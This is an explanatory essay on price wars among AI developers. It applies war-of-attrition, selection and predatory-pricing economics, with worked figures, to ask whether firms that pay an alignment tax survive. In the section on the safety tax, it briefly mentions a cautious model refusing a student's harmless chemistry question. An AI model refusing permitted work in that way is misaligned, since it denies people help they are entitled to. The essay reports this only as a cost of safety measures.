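# Price wars among AI developers and whether firms that pay for safety survive them

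## What it means for safety spending to be competed away

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, train large AI models and sell access to them. Several offer models that do much the same work, so they compete on price as well as quality. Some sell at a loss, cover the loss with investors' money and hope a rival gives up first. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, in which each side pays to stay in and whoever stays longest wins a prize. Here the prize is the profit a firm can earn once its rival has left.

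AI developers spend money on safety when they test models for dangerous abilities, build filters against misuse and study whether a model does what its developers intend. Other things equal, a developer that spends more on this than its rivals has higher costs, which put it at a disadvantage in a price war. So a developer that pays for safety while its rivals do not seems bound either to go out of business or to cut its spending to their level. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as the standard objection to expensive safety measures, which is that a laboratory that pays for them "gets undercut by one that doesn't". How far the objection holds depends on how much safety measures cost a developer and how much money they bring in.

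### The safety tax

A developer's safety tax, also called its alignment tax, is what it gives up for safety. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, warns that the word "tax" can mislead because it includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. For a company in a price war, the tax also includes delays and refused business.

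The most obvious safety expense is staff. A developer pays people to spend weeks trying to get weapon-making instructions out of a new model, and those people build nothing that a customer buys. Safety also uses computing power. For example, a second, smaller model may read every question before the main model answers it, and the chips that run it cannot serve customers at the same time. Safety testing can also delay sales, since a finished model that spends an extra month in tests earns nothing that month, while a rival's model does. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites this episode as evidence that such risks are no longer hypothetical.

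Safety measures can also weaken a developer's product. A cautious model may refuse a chemistry student's harmless homework question because it resembles a dangerous one. Safety training can reduce some of a model's general ability too. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites studies in which training a model on people's ratings of its answers lowered its scores on reasoning tests, by amounts that varied from task to task. Developers also lose business when they turn down contracts. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases, according to *Anthropic's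 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The size of the safety tax, the total extra cost of making a system safe, matters a good deal. According to LessWrong, nobody would have a reason to sell an unsafe system if there were no tax, and a safe system would be useless if the tax were at its maximum. For cases in between, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses: find ways to get developers to pay the tax, or do research that reduces it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* suggests a way to reduce it. Suppose a safeguard makes a task a hundred times as expensive, but a developer applies it only to the riskiest task in every thousand. If an ordinary task costs 1 unit, the average cost per task is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, an increase of about 10%. However, the developer must know in advance which task is the risky one. The calculation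 also covers only computing power and leaves out delay and refused contracts.

Safety can bring money in, too. The net safety tax is the safety tax minus the revenue or savings that safety brings the same firm. Say a developer pays $400 million a year for safety, and that its record wins over banks that would otherwise have bought elsewhere and that bring in $550 million after the cost of serving them:

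safety tax − revenue and savings from safety = net safety tax

$400 million − $550 million = −$150 million

This developer would be poorer if it stopped spending on safety. If the banks had brought in only $100 million, the net tax would be $300 million, and a rival that skipped the spending could undercut the developer. The standard objection therefore applies only where the net tax is positive.

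Which of the two cases is more likely depends partly on the customers. CNAS expects companies and governments to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one and do not bear all of the harm themselves. But a government buyer can also want fewer restrictions, as in the Pentagon dispute. Only measurement can show whether safety spending helps or hurts a particular company.

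### How a developer makes and loses money

Developers sell the use of their models by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and usually quote prices per million tokens. Training a model is a large cost that the developer pays before it can sell any tokens, whether or not anyone buys them. Serving each token then takes some chip time and electricity. The gap between the price and the serving cost has to cover training, staff and the next model.

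A hypothetical example shows why a safety tax is so hard to sustain in a price war. Suppose training costs $3 billion and serving a million tokens costs $2. One developer is a safety-investing firm, meaning it pays a larger safety tax than its rivals. It runs an extra check on every request, which adds 50 cents per million tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Rival's margin | Rival must sell, to recover training | Safety-investing firm's margin | Safety-investing firm must sell |
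|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $3.00 | 1 quadrillion tokens | $2.50 | 1.2 quadrillion tokens |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 3 quadrillion tokens | $0.50 | 6 quadrillion tokens |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | 6 quadrillion tokens | $0.00 | no amount is enough |

The check costs 50 cents in every row, but the margin it comes out of shrinks. At $5 it takes a sixth of the margin, at $3 half, and at $2.50 all of it. (Salaries and testing behave differently. They are roughly fixed sums, so they weigh less per token on a developer that sells a lot.)

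Anthropic's actual margins in 2026 were some way from those in the bottom row. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the prospectus that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and had $5.6 billion in computing costs. In the last quarter of 2025, it had taken in less than 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs.

A developer that spends more than it earns needs money from investors who buy its shares or lend to it. The outcome of a war of attrition depends on how long each developer can keep this up, and the headline loss is a poor guide to that. A developer's operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. OpenAI's was $20.92 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on accounts that Ed Zitron reported and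 the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's net loss, which also counts items outside the running of the business, was almost three times as large, at $60.4 billion.

Cash burn is the net cash a firm uses up in a period, and it can differ greatly from the firm's reported loss. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion, but its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of the loss arose because the company's shares had gained value. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in the notes' value as a loss to the company, even though it pays out no cash. For the previous year, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of a $42 billion loss to an accounting charge.

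Runway is how long a firm can keep operating at its current cash burn without new funding. A firm with $12 billion that burns $1 billion a month has a runway of one year. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by Tully's count and burned no cash in the first half of 2026, so on those figures it was not on course to run out of money. That could change quickly if sales stalled, because the company has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about 70% of them.

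### Selection and adaptation

A price war can reduce safety spending in a market through selection, where firms that invest in safety leave or shrink, or through adaptation, where firms stay and spend less on safety.

Safety spending can be competed away without any firm going bankrupt if market share shifts to firms that spend less on safety. If two developers each have half the market, and one spends 10% of its revenue on safety while the other spends 2%, the market average is 6%. If the first developer's share falls to a fifth of the market, the average drops to 3.6%, even though neither firm has changed its policy.

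Safety spending can also be lost through adaptation, when firms survive by cutting it. If five developers each spend 10% on safety before a price war and all survive it spending 2%, a count of bankruptcies would find none, yet four fifths of the safety spending would be gone. Comparing the survivors could also miss the decline, because "safety-investing" describes a firm's spending relative to its rivals. A developer that cut from 10% to 3% while the others cut to 2% would still count as safety-investing. Detecting adaptation requires before-and-after records of the same firm, covering how many weeks it tests a model, how much computing power it gives its safety staff and which promises it has rewritten. Companies publish this information inconsistently, whereas shutdowns make the news, and anyone who looks only at shutdowns will tend to conclude that safety survived.

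### The argument that markets weed out costly behaviour

Economists had a general version of this worry long before AI companies existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian started from the observation that managers cannot maximise profit in a world they cannot predict. In his account, the market still produces orderly results because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever they were trying to do.

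One of his examples applies almost directly to safety. If wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce, the average firm still comes to use less labour, because firms that happened to use less now have lower costs than the others and more of them survive. Likewise, if the price of tokens falls, selection favours developers that happened to run fewer safety checks, so the average developer comes to run fewer checks even if none has cut its own.

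Alchian then added imitation to his account. Since firms cannot work out the best policy, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. If the winner of a price war spent little on safety, other firms may cut their own safety spending, even if the winner succeeded for another reason, such as a better model or a richer parent company.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that firms that stray from maximising their returns lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had maximised. On this view, the market will tend to remove a positive net safety tax, because paying it lowers a developer's returns. On Alchian's view, a firm needs only to make some profit, and its survival depends on how it performs against its actual rivals. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". A developer can therefore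 keep paying the tax for as long as its rivals waste more on advertising or badly chosen data centres than it spends on safety.

### Outside money and willing buyers

Friedman allowed for an exception in which a business that loses resources can last if somebody keeps adding more from outside. This exception matters little in most industries, but AI developers have normally operated this way. Mowshowitz puts the money Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, of which he counts $131 billion as still on hand, somewhat more than Tully's figure. A firm in that position can pay a substantial safety tax for years if its investors tolerate it.

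Anthropic's legal form and voting structure would make it hard for outside shareholders to force a cut in safety spending. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters after the share sale. But Anthropic could still choose to cut safety spending itself, because a company that wants to raise more money has reason to please investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

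The other limit on the weeding-out argument is that buyers may want the costly behaviour and pay for it. The most useful source on this, Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), is sceptical. It asks why practices that most people condemn spread anyway, and its first case is child labour. Children are cheaper to hire than adults, so once one shoemaker hires them and lowers its prices, the others must adapt by hiring children too or be selected out by going under. Shleifer also describes a milder route. Owners may value decent conduct as people value holidays, and buy more of it as they get richer. When a rival's cost-cutting brings prices down, an owner's income falls and he is willing to pay for less decency, even if his firm is in no danger.

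Shleifer finds the argument that ethical firms can charge higher prices "not compelling". He grants that public opinion may eventually matter, but until then shoppers choose the lower price and few ask who made the product. He makes an exception for firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, which earns extra from its brand and can afford to give in to protesters. He is also more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, though this does little to help a developer with only enough cash for eighteen months.

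The shoe comparison fits safety spending that protects third parties better than spending that protects the buyer. Child labor doesn't make a shoe worse for the person who buys it, but a model that leaks a bank's records or deletes its files harms the bank, so the bank has a selfish reason to pay for safeguards against that. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. If buyers keep any safety spending from being competed away, it will probably be the spending that protects them, and Shleifer's argument would still apply to the rest.

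Later theorists have disputed how general that argument is. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) proves that intense competition need not change the conduct of profitable suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. But it finds that competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits, which matters for AI because these are the developers most likely to pay more for safety than their rivals. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals might be an example of such specialising, but a few large firms make the most capable models.

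### What to ask of a price war

These arguments are not enough to predict how a given price war will end. Learning from a past price war requires knowing which firms left the market, which cut safety spending, and how much the cost of safety contributed to either outcome.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, because a careful developer may fail for other reasons, such as a worse model or investors who lost patience. A rough test is to subtract the safety tax from the firm's costs and see whether the outcome changes. A firm that loses $2 billion a year and pays a net safety tax of $100 million would still have lost $1.9 billion without it, so safety spending is unlikely to have caused its failure. If the firm had lost $120 million, the same tax would account for most of the loss. For a firm that cut its safety spending and survived, the test is whether it could have stayed in the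 market without the cut.

Firms can survive or fail by luck, whatever they spend on safety. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, by luck alone. Long survival therefore proves little unless we know how many started. With AI developers, the problem is instead that so few have competed at the frontier that a single exit, or a single careful firm that prospers, could easily be chance.

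## Which firm quits first when one pays for safety

John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to model contests between animals. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) recounts how economists then applied it to price wars and bargaining. In the simplest version with two AI developers, one of which pays a safety tax, the developer that pays the tax is, implausibly, slightly more likely to win. Later theorists found several changes to the model that reverse this result.

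### Two developers and one tax

Suppose two developers, N and S, sell similar models below cost. While both stay in the market, N loses L = $10 billion a year. S loses $11 billion because it also pays a safety tax of s = $1 billion a year. Once one firm leaves, the other raises its prices and earns M = $20 billion a year forever, or $19 billion if it is S, which keeps paying the tax. The firm that leaves earns nothing from then on. Both firms can borrow without limit (limited cash changes the contest considerably).

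Money that arrives later is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of r = 10% a year, an endless yearly profit of M is worth M/r today, which gives these figures:

| Billions of dollars, unless marked | N | S |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss while both stay | 10 | 11 |
| Yearly profit once alone | 20 | 19 |
| Prize (value today of that profit) | 200 | 190 |
| Longest worthwhile wait for a rival sure to leave | 11.0 years | 10.0 years |

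The last row shows the longest each firm would wait for the other to leave if it knew the exact date. N would wait up to 11 years for S, because its losses over a longer wait would outweigh the prize. The tax reduces S's limit to 10 years, so one would expect S to give up first.

### Why the taxed firm seems to win

Neither firm can gain from a predictable plan to fight for a while and then leave. If S knew that N would leave in year three, S would stay until then, and N would have done better to leave on the first day. In the solution that Maynard Smith studied, neither firm can therefore predict when the other will leave. Each has a constant exit rate, which is its chance per year of leaving if it is still in the market. The two rates form an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own.

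The rates follow from indifference, since a firm will leave at random only if staying and leaving are equally good. For S, one more year costs L + s. (Strictly, the argument applies to a very short period, but the proportions are the same.) What S gets for that money is the chance that N leaves, which would bring S a prize of (M − s)/r. The two balance when

N's exit rate × (M − s)/r = L + s

N's exit rate = (L + s)r/(M − s) = 11 × 0.1/19 ≈ 0.058

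N goes through the same calculation without the tax:

S's exit rate = Lr/M = 10 × 0.1/20 = 0.050

N is thus a little more likely than S to quit in any given year. The chance that N quits first is its share of the combined exit rate, 0.058/(0.058 + 0.050), or about 54%. The contest lasts a little over nine years on average.

A bigger tax makes the result stranger:

| Safety tax, billions a year | N's exit rate | S's exit rate | Chance that S outlasts N |
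|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 80% |

The tax on S does not change S's own exit rate, because that rate is whatever keeps N indifferent between staying and leaving, and N does not pay the tax. The tax raises N's exit rate instead, because staying is now more expensive for S, and S will stay only if N is more likely to leave.

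S would improve its odds just as much by committing to waste $5 billion a year as by spending it on safety. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the pattern "quirky", and economists have other reasons to distrust it. S is indifferent between leaving at a rate of 0.050 and leaving at 0.03 or 0.2, but only 0.050 keeps N indifferent between staying and quitting. S also gains nothing on average, because its expected losses and expected winnings, discounted to the first day, are both about $53 billion. Myatt notes that Maynard Smith himself described this lack of net benefit as an apparent "absurdity".

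The model also allows answers other than the 54%. In another equilibrium, S leaves on the first day because it expects N never to leave, and N stays because it expects S to leave at any moment. N then collects $200 billion without a price war. The roles can also be reversed, with N leaving on the first day because it expects S never to leave. The outcome depends on which firm both sides believe to be stubborn.

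Hendricks and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria between these extremes. In each, one firm, but never both, may leave on the first day with some probability, and if it stays, the exit rates above apply. If S leaves at once with a probability of 20%, its chance of outlasting N falls from 54% to 43%. When both firms are assumed to know each other's costs, a theorist can therefore get any figure between 0 and 100% by choosing which firm may leave at once and with what probability.

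### Markets that fluctuate

The equilibrium in which each firm quits at random at a steady rate is also fragile. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) models two firms that receive different payoffs for leaving a market whose conditions vary at random. A safety tax fits this model because a firm that saves $1 billion a year by leaving has the same incentives as an untaxed firm that would receive $10 billion when it left.

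In the model, a firm gambles only when conditions are so bad that it would leave if it knew its rival never would. S reaches that point sooner than N as conditions worsen. But the gamble requires both firms to be indifferent under the same conditions, so any difference between them, however small, rules it out. There is still an equilibrium in which S leaves once the market is bad enough and, if the firms are similar enough, a second in which N does. A small tax therefore doesn't determine which firm leaves first.

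Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, replied that firms can still gamble on when to quit, but in a different way. In their example, the firm with less to gain from leaving gambles only when conditions touch one particular level, while the other leaves for certain if they fall to a still lower one. So costly fighting between unequal firms is possible after all. Their model also predicts that the two firms' market values move in opposite directions for as long as the fight goes on, which researchers could test using share prices.

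### Private costs restore the expected order

Rival developers do not know each other's costs exactly. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that each know their own cost but not their rival's. The longer both stay, the more pessimistic each becomes about outlasting the other, since a rival with high costs would probably have left already. Fudenberg and Tirole also assume some chance that a firm's costs are so low that it would stay for ever whatever its rival did, and this assumption gives the model a single equilibrium.

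*War of Attrition*, by Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), has a simpler version that fits the example. Suppose each developer takes in $20 billion a year while both stay and $50 billion a year once it is alone. N has annual costs of $30 billion and S has annual costs of $31 billion, which reproduces the losses and profits above. Each knows only that the other's costs are between $15 billion and $55 billion, with every value equally likely. There is a one-in-eight chance that the rival's costs are below $20 billion, in which case it makes money even in a shared market and never leaves.

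A firm with costs of c billion now leaves at the moment when waiting a little longer costs as much as it can be expected to bring in:

rival's exit rate at that moment × (50 − c)/r = c − 20

For S this gives 0.058 and for N 0.050, as before, but the rival's exit rate now falls over time. It starts very high because the firms with the highest costs leave almost at once, and it declines as only lower-cost firms remain. After 5.4 years the rate has dropped to 0.058 and waiting is no longer worthwhile for S, so it leaves. N would have stayed until the rate reached 0.050, after 6.6 years.

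The tax shortens S's stay by 1.2 years, and in this version the firm with the higher total costs always leaves first. That gives S a reason to cut its safety spending, though the model doesn't include that option. The tax decides the contest only when S's other costs are lower than N's by less than $1 billion. If both firms' other costs fell at random within the $40 billion range, this would happen in about one contest in forty.

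Oprea and colleagues also tested the theory in a laboratory, with nearly 200 participants and 3,800 contests. Each participant drew a private cost and decided in real time when to leave. In the later rounds, the player with the higher cost left first in 76% of contests and the player with the lower cost in 18%. The rest ended before anyone had left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time. The lower-cost player left first mostly when the costs were close, as they would be for two otherwise equal firms if one paid a small safety tax. The experiment shows that people can find the predicted strategy without solving equations, but the stakes were about $15 per person, so it shows less about how boards would act with billions to lose. Takahashi (2013) studied an actual industry in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, adapting the Fudenberg–Tirole model to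 markets with more than two firms and applying it to American cinemas as demand for them declined.

This result depends on more than secrecy about costs. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, showed that a contest with private information generally still has a continuum of equilibria. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives a case in which one player can hold out nine times as long as an equally strong rival, and neither has a reason to change. Fudenberg and Tirole's model removes the extra equilibria by including the possibility that a rival never leaves. Against such a rival, a weak firm that threatens to fight for ever might have to do so and bear the full losses, so the threat is no longer free.

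### When everyone knows which firm pays

In the example with private costs, N does not know that S in particular pays a safety tax. Real developers can see much of each other's safety spending, because rivals publish test results, delay releases and turn down contracts in public. Myatt examines what happens when contestants start with different reputations for strength. A strong player is one that probably values the prize highly relative to its cost of fighting.

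To get a single equilibrium, he changes the game slightly in one of three ways. A player may have a small chance of being unable to quit, the winner may have to pay a little for the time it had planned to stay, or a distant deadline may end the fight and award the prize at random. In all three cases, as the change shrinks towards zero, the player that others perceive as weaker leaves immediately, even if it is actually the stronger one.

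This happens because a threat to fight for a very long time is believable only from a player that might value the prize enormously. Such extreme values are unlikely for either player, but many times more likely for the one with the stronger reputation. A publicly known tax worsens S's best case, and in the limit that is enough to make S quit first. The tax lowers the value of S's prize by only 5%, from $200 billion to $190 billion, yet S could lose the whole prize on the first day because of it. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, reached a similar conclusion by adding a specific "irrational" strategy for each player. Depending on which strategies they added, the weaker player, for instance the more impatient one, conceded at once.

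Myatt acknowledges that the weaker player quits immediately only if the disturbance is very small. In one of his examples, the weaker player's prize is worth on average two thirds of the stronger player's, and the deadline comes when fighting has cost ten times the stronger player's average prize. A weaker player with a typical valuation then has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more than its rival does, but its bad reputation means it wins only 15% of the time.

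Theorists also disagree about how widely these methods work. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that two of the usual disturbances select a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit to what the prize could be worth to a player, whereas Myatt's results include cases without one. The disagreement hardly matters for AI developers, because their possible profits have an upper limit.

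In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), the newer, published version of the argument, small differences in perceived strength still have large effects, and uncertainty about a player tends to make it stronger. Rivals of a developer with secret accounts have to allow for the possibility that it might be very profitable. A developer that publishes its accounts gives up some of this advantage, unless the figures are better than its rivals had feared.

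An obvious objection to instant exit is that price wars do happen, and some last for years. Myatt suggests that the weaker firm may fight on in the hope that new information will reverse the ranking. This seems plausible for AI, where one good model can change opinions of a company within weeks. A firm that pays for safety and looks weak in March could sensibly accept losses until its next release in June.

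### Size, shrinking markets and crowded ones

A larger firm does not necessarily last longer. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) studied a declining industry in which firms have the same cost per unit but different market shares, and found that the largest firm leaves first. As demand shrinks, the large firm would eventually lose money even as a monopolist, while a smaller one could still cover its costs. Shortly before that point, the small firm is certain to stay, and the large firm knows this, so it leaves a little earlier. That makes it worthwhile for the small firm to stay from a little earlier still. Repeating this reasoning shows that the large firm leaves as soon as the market can no longer support both.

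Economies of scale can reverse the order of exit, but in the numerical examples the large firm needed a surprisingly big cost advantage. A safety tax, like larger size, makes a firm quit earlier. Suppose the safety-investing firm, S, would become unprofitable in year 19 even with the market to itself, and its rival, N, in year 20. S then leaves first, long before year 19. A safety-investing firm might still outlast its rival if it were much smaller. These results don't carry over directly to a growing market like the one for AI, because it has no final date from which to reason backwards.

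When more than two firms compete, many may quit at the start. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) models a market with more firms than it can support. The firms that value the prize least drop out instantly, until only one too many remains. If five developers compete in a market that can support two, then two leave at once and three fight over the two places. A safety tax lowers what the prize is worth to a firm, so it makes that firm more likely to leave early. A tax too small to affect the outcome between the two strongest firms could still determine which firm only just avoids dropping out at the start.

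This result depends on a firm's costs ending when it quits. When firms keep paying until the whole contest is over, as in a dispute over a technical standard, Klemperer and Bulow find that each firm's exit time no longer depends on how many rivals it has or what they do. Myatt objects that the original result also assumes that firms look alike from the outside. If everyone can tell which firms are weakest, all three surplus developers might leave at once, leaving no fight to observe. Klemperer and Bulow acknowledge that possibility in a footnote.

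### Which assumptions matter for AI developers

The example assumes that only one firm can survive in the market. If the market can support both, the comparison between them matters much less. Suppose each developer would earn $3 billion a year in the shared market before any safety tax. After its $1 billion tax, S makes $2 billion and has no reason to leave, however long N stays. S would leave only if its tax exceeded $3 billion, whether or not N also paid one. Firms may still delay a costly step when waiting is profitable, but they face a different pressure. In *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026), the wait ends because a stock that earns money while it lasts, such as inventory or an unused allocation of computing power, is running down.

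The prize is unlikely to stay fixed either. If the survivor's expected profit doubled to $40 billion a year, N would wait up to 16.1 years for a rival sure to leave and S up to 15.1. Market growth would therefore help a firm that invests in safety, because the same tax would shorten its maximum wait by a smaller proportion. But when the tax takes the form of delay, N may have the better model by the time one of them quits, and S's prize then shrinks by more than the cost of the tests. The prize could also disappear for everyone in a disaster, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models.

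A developer that stops training frontier models may later return, since it can keep some of its engineers and sell older models until prices rise. If it returned after three years and ended the survivor's high profits, N's prize would be worth $52 billion instead of $200 billion. N would then wait at most 4.2 years before quitting and S at most 3.7, even before counting what S might earn after its return. The chance to return gives both firms less reason to hold out, and a safety-investing firm loses less by quitting first. How easily a firm can return depends on whether it can still find chips, staff and investors.

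A firm may also still have costs after it leaves, which makes the safety tax matter more. Suppose $4 billion of each firm's yearly costs are payments on computing contracts that it cannot cancel. It owes this money whether it stays or leaves, so leaving does not save it. The longest worthwhile waits rise to 16.1 years for N and 14.6 for S. The gap between them grows from one year to about a year and a half because S can still avoid the safety tax by leaving.

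The most important assumption is that safety brings in no revenue. If it does bring in revenue, the safety tax net of that revenue replaces s throughout. If S's safety record brought in $1.5 billion a year, during the contest and afterwards, its net tax would be minus $0.5 billion and its net costs would be $29.5 billion, against N's $30 billion. In the version with private costs, N would then leave first, after 6.6 years, because S would be willing to hold out for 7.3.

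The timing of that revenue also matters, because customers may pay extra for a safer model only while they have a choice of supplier. In that case, the extra revenue stops once N quits, but S still pays the tax, which reduces its later profit to $19 billion a year. In these models, a firm's staying power depends on the ratio of its yearly loss during the price war to its yearly profit afterward. N loses $10 billion and would later earn $20 billion. To match that ratio, S has to cut its loss from $11 billion to $9.5 billion. It would therefore need $1.5 billion a year in extra revenue from safety during the price war to make up for a tax of $1 billion.

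## Deep pockets and predatory pricing

The two developers in the previous section, N and S, could borrow without limit, but real firms can run out of money. If each firm knows how much cash the other has, the contest has only one possible outcome, and a small safety tax can determine which firm wins.

### Two firms with limited cash

As before, N loses $10 billion a year and S loses $11 billion, for prizes worth $200 billion and $190 billion respectively. If each firm has $50 billion in cash and cannot raise more, N can cover its losses for 50/10 = 5 years and S for 50/11, or about 4.5 years.

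We can solve this contest by working backward from its end. If both firms fight, S runs out of money after four and a half years and must leave, while N still has about $4.5 billion and collects the prize. N would accept up to 11 years of losses to outlast a rival that was sure to leave, so it has no reason to quit before S does. S can work this out on the first day, so it quits at once rather than lose $50 billion and have to leave anyway.

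Larger reserves don't help S if N has them too. With $200 billion each, S could last 18.2 years and N 20. N would wait 11 years for S to go bankrupt, but not 18.2. After year 7.2, S's bankruptcy would be less than 11 years away, so N would certainly stay and S would have no reason to go on. S would therefore leave by year 7.2. N is willing to wait that long, so S again quits on the first day.

S wins if its runway is longer than N's, which requires

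S's cash/11 > N's cash/10

If N has $50 billion, S needs more than $55 billion. The tax matters only in a narrow range:

| S's cash, when N has $50 billion | S's runway with the tax | Quits at once | S's runway without the tax | Quits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | 4.1 years | S | 4.5 years | S |
| $52 billion | 4.7 years | S | 5.2 years | N |
| $60 billion | 5.5 years | N | 6.0 years | N |

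Below $50 billion, S would lose even if it spent nothing extra on safety, and above $55 billion it wins despite the tax. A small tax decides the contest only between firms that are otherwise nearly equal, and one good funding round could easily outweigh it. A tax of $5 billion a year would change the outcome over a much wider range, from $50 billion to $75 billion.

In 1966, the economist Lester Telser proposed that the firm with the "long purse" wins a price war. Jean-Pierre Benoit later built a model in which a newcomer with limited cash never enters a monopolist's market. *Financially Constrained Entry in a Game with Incomplete Information* (Benoit, 1984) then adds the monopolist's suspicion that the newcomer may have committed itself to fight until its money runs out. In this second model, newcomers sometimes enter, price wars can follow, and either side may give up. Developers that can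 only guess at each other's reserves are closer to the second model, and they would struggle to detect a 10% difference in how long their cash would last.

### Why investors may not refill the purse

In the example, S quits because it lacks about $5 billion, even though it is competing for a prize of $190 billion. An investor who understood this would lend S the money, so N could no longer count on S going bankrupt. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan explain in *Predatory Pricing* that economists mostly gave up the simple deep-pocket theory for this reason.

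*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) shows why a firm in a price war might not get a loan. Investors cannot watch everything managers do with their money, so they threaten to stop funding a firm after poor results. The threat disciplines managers, but it also gives a rival a reason to hurt the firm's results so that investors stop funding it.

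An example with invented figures shows how such a contract works. A start-up needs $10 billion from investors in each of two years. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the business takes in $55 billion in a good year and $5 billion in a bad one. The average is $30 billion, so the business is well worth funding, but the investors cannot verify what it takes in. If they funded only one year, the managers would always report a bad year, repay $5 billion and keep the rest. The investors would lose $5 billion, so they would not lend.

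With two years, the investors can make the second round of funding depend on a large repayment after the first year. In the second year, the managers would take in $30 billion on average and repay only $5 billion, so they expect to keep $25 billion. After a good first year, they will pay up to that amount on top of the basic $5 billion to continue. If the first year is bad, the investors stop and lose $5 billion. If it is good, they put in $20 billion over the two years and get back $35 billion, a gain of $15 billion. Their average gain is $5 billion.

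Now suppose a rival can raise the chance of a bad first year from 50% to 80% by cutting its prices, which costs it $4.5 billion. The rival gains $20 billion if the start-up closes. The price cut makes closure 30 percentage points more likely, which is worth $6 billion on average, so the attack is profitable. The investors now lose $1 billion on average, and they would not have funded the start-up if they had foreseen the attack.

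To discourage the rival from cutting prices, the investors can make funding depend less on results. For example, they could promise a 25% chance of renewal after a bad year. A price cut would then raise the chance of closure by only 22.5 percentage points. That is worth $4.5 billion to the rival, no more than the cut costs. But managers who falsely report a bad year would also have some chance of renewal, so they will pay the investors less after a good year. Alternatively, the investors could refuse renewal 25% of the time after a good year, which discourages the rival just as much. The last column below shows the results if safety spending reduces the start-up's income by $1 billion a year.

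| When the investors renew funding | Rival attacks? | Investors' average gain, no tax | Investors' average gain, $1 billion tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a good year, with no rival able to attack | No | $5.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Only after a good year | Yes | −$1.0 billion | −$2.2 billion |
| Always after a good year, a quarter of the time after a bad one | No | $1.3 billion | −$0.4 billion |
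| Three quarters of the time after a good year, never after a bad one | No | $2.5 billion | $1.1 billion |

Investors would still fund the start-up if it faced only the tax or only the rival. When it faces both, they would lose money on the more generous contract, which leaves only a contract that sometimes closes the start-up after a success. With higher profits, the investors could afford either contract.

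Both protective contracts work only if the rival knows about them and believes them. A promise to renew after a bad year is hard to believe, because the investors expect to lose money by renewing and would rather break it. The attack doesn't depend on fooling anyone. *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, an earlier version of Bolton and Scharfstein's paper, points out that everyone in the model knows the firm's business is worth continuing.

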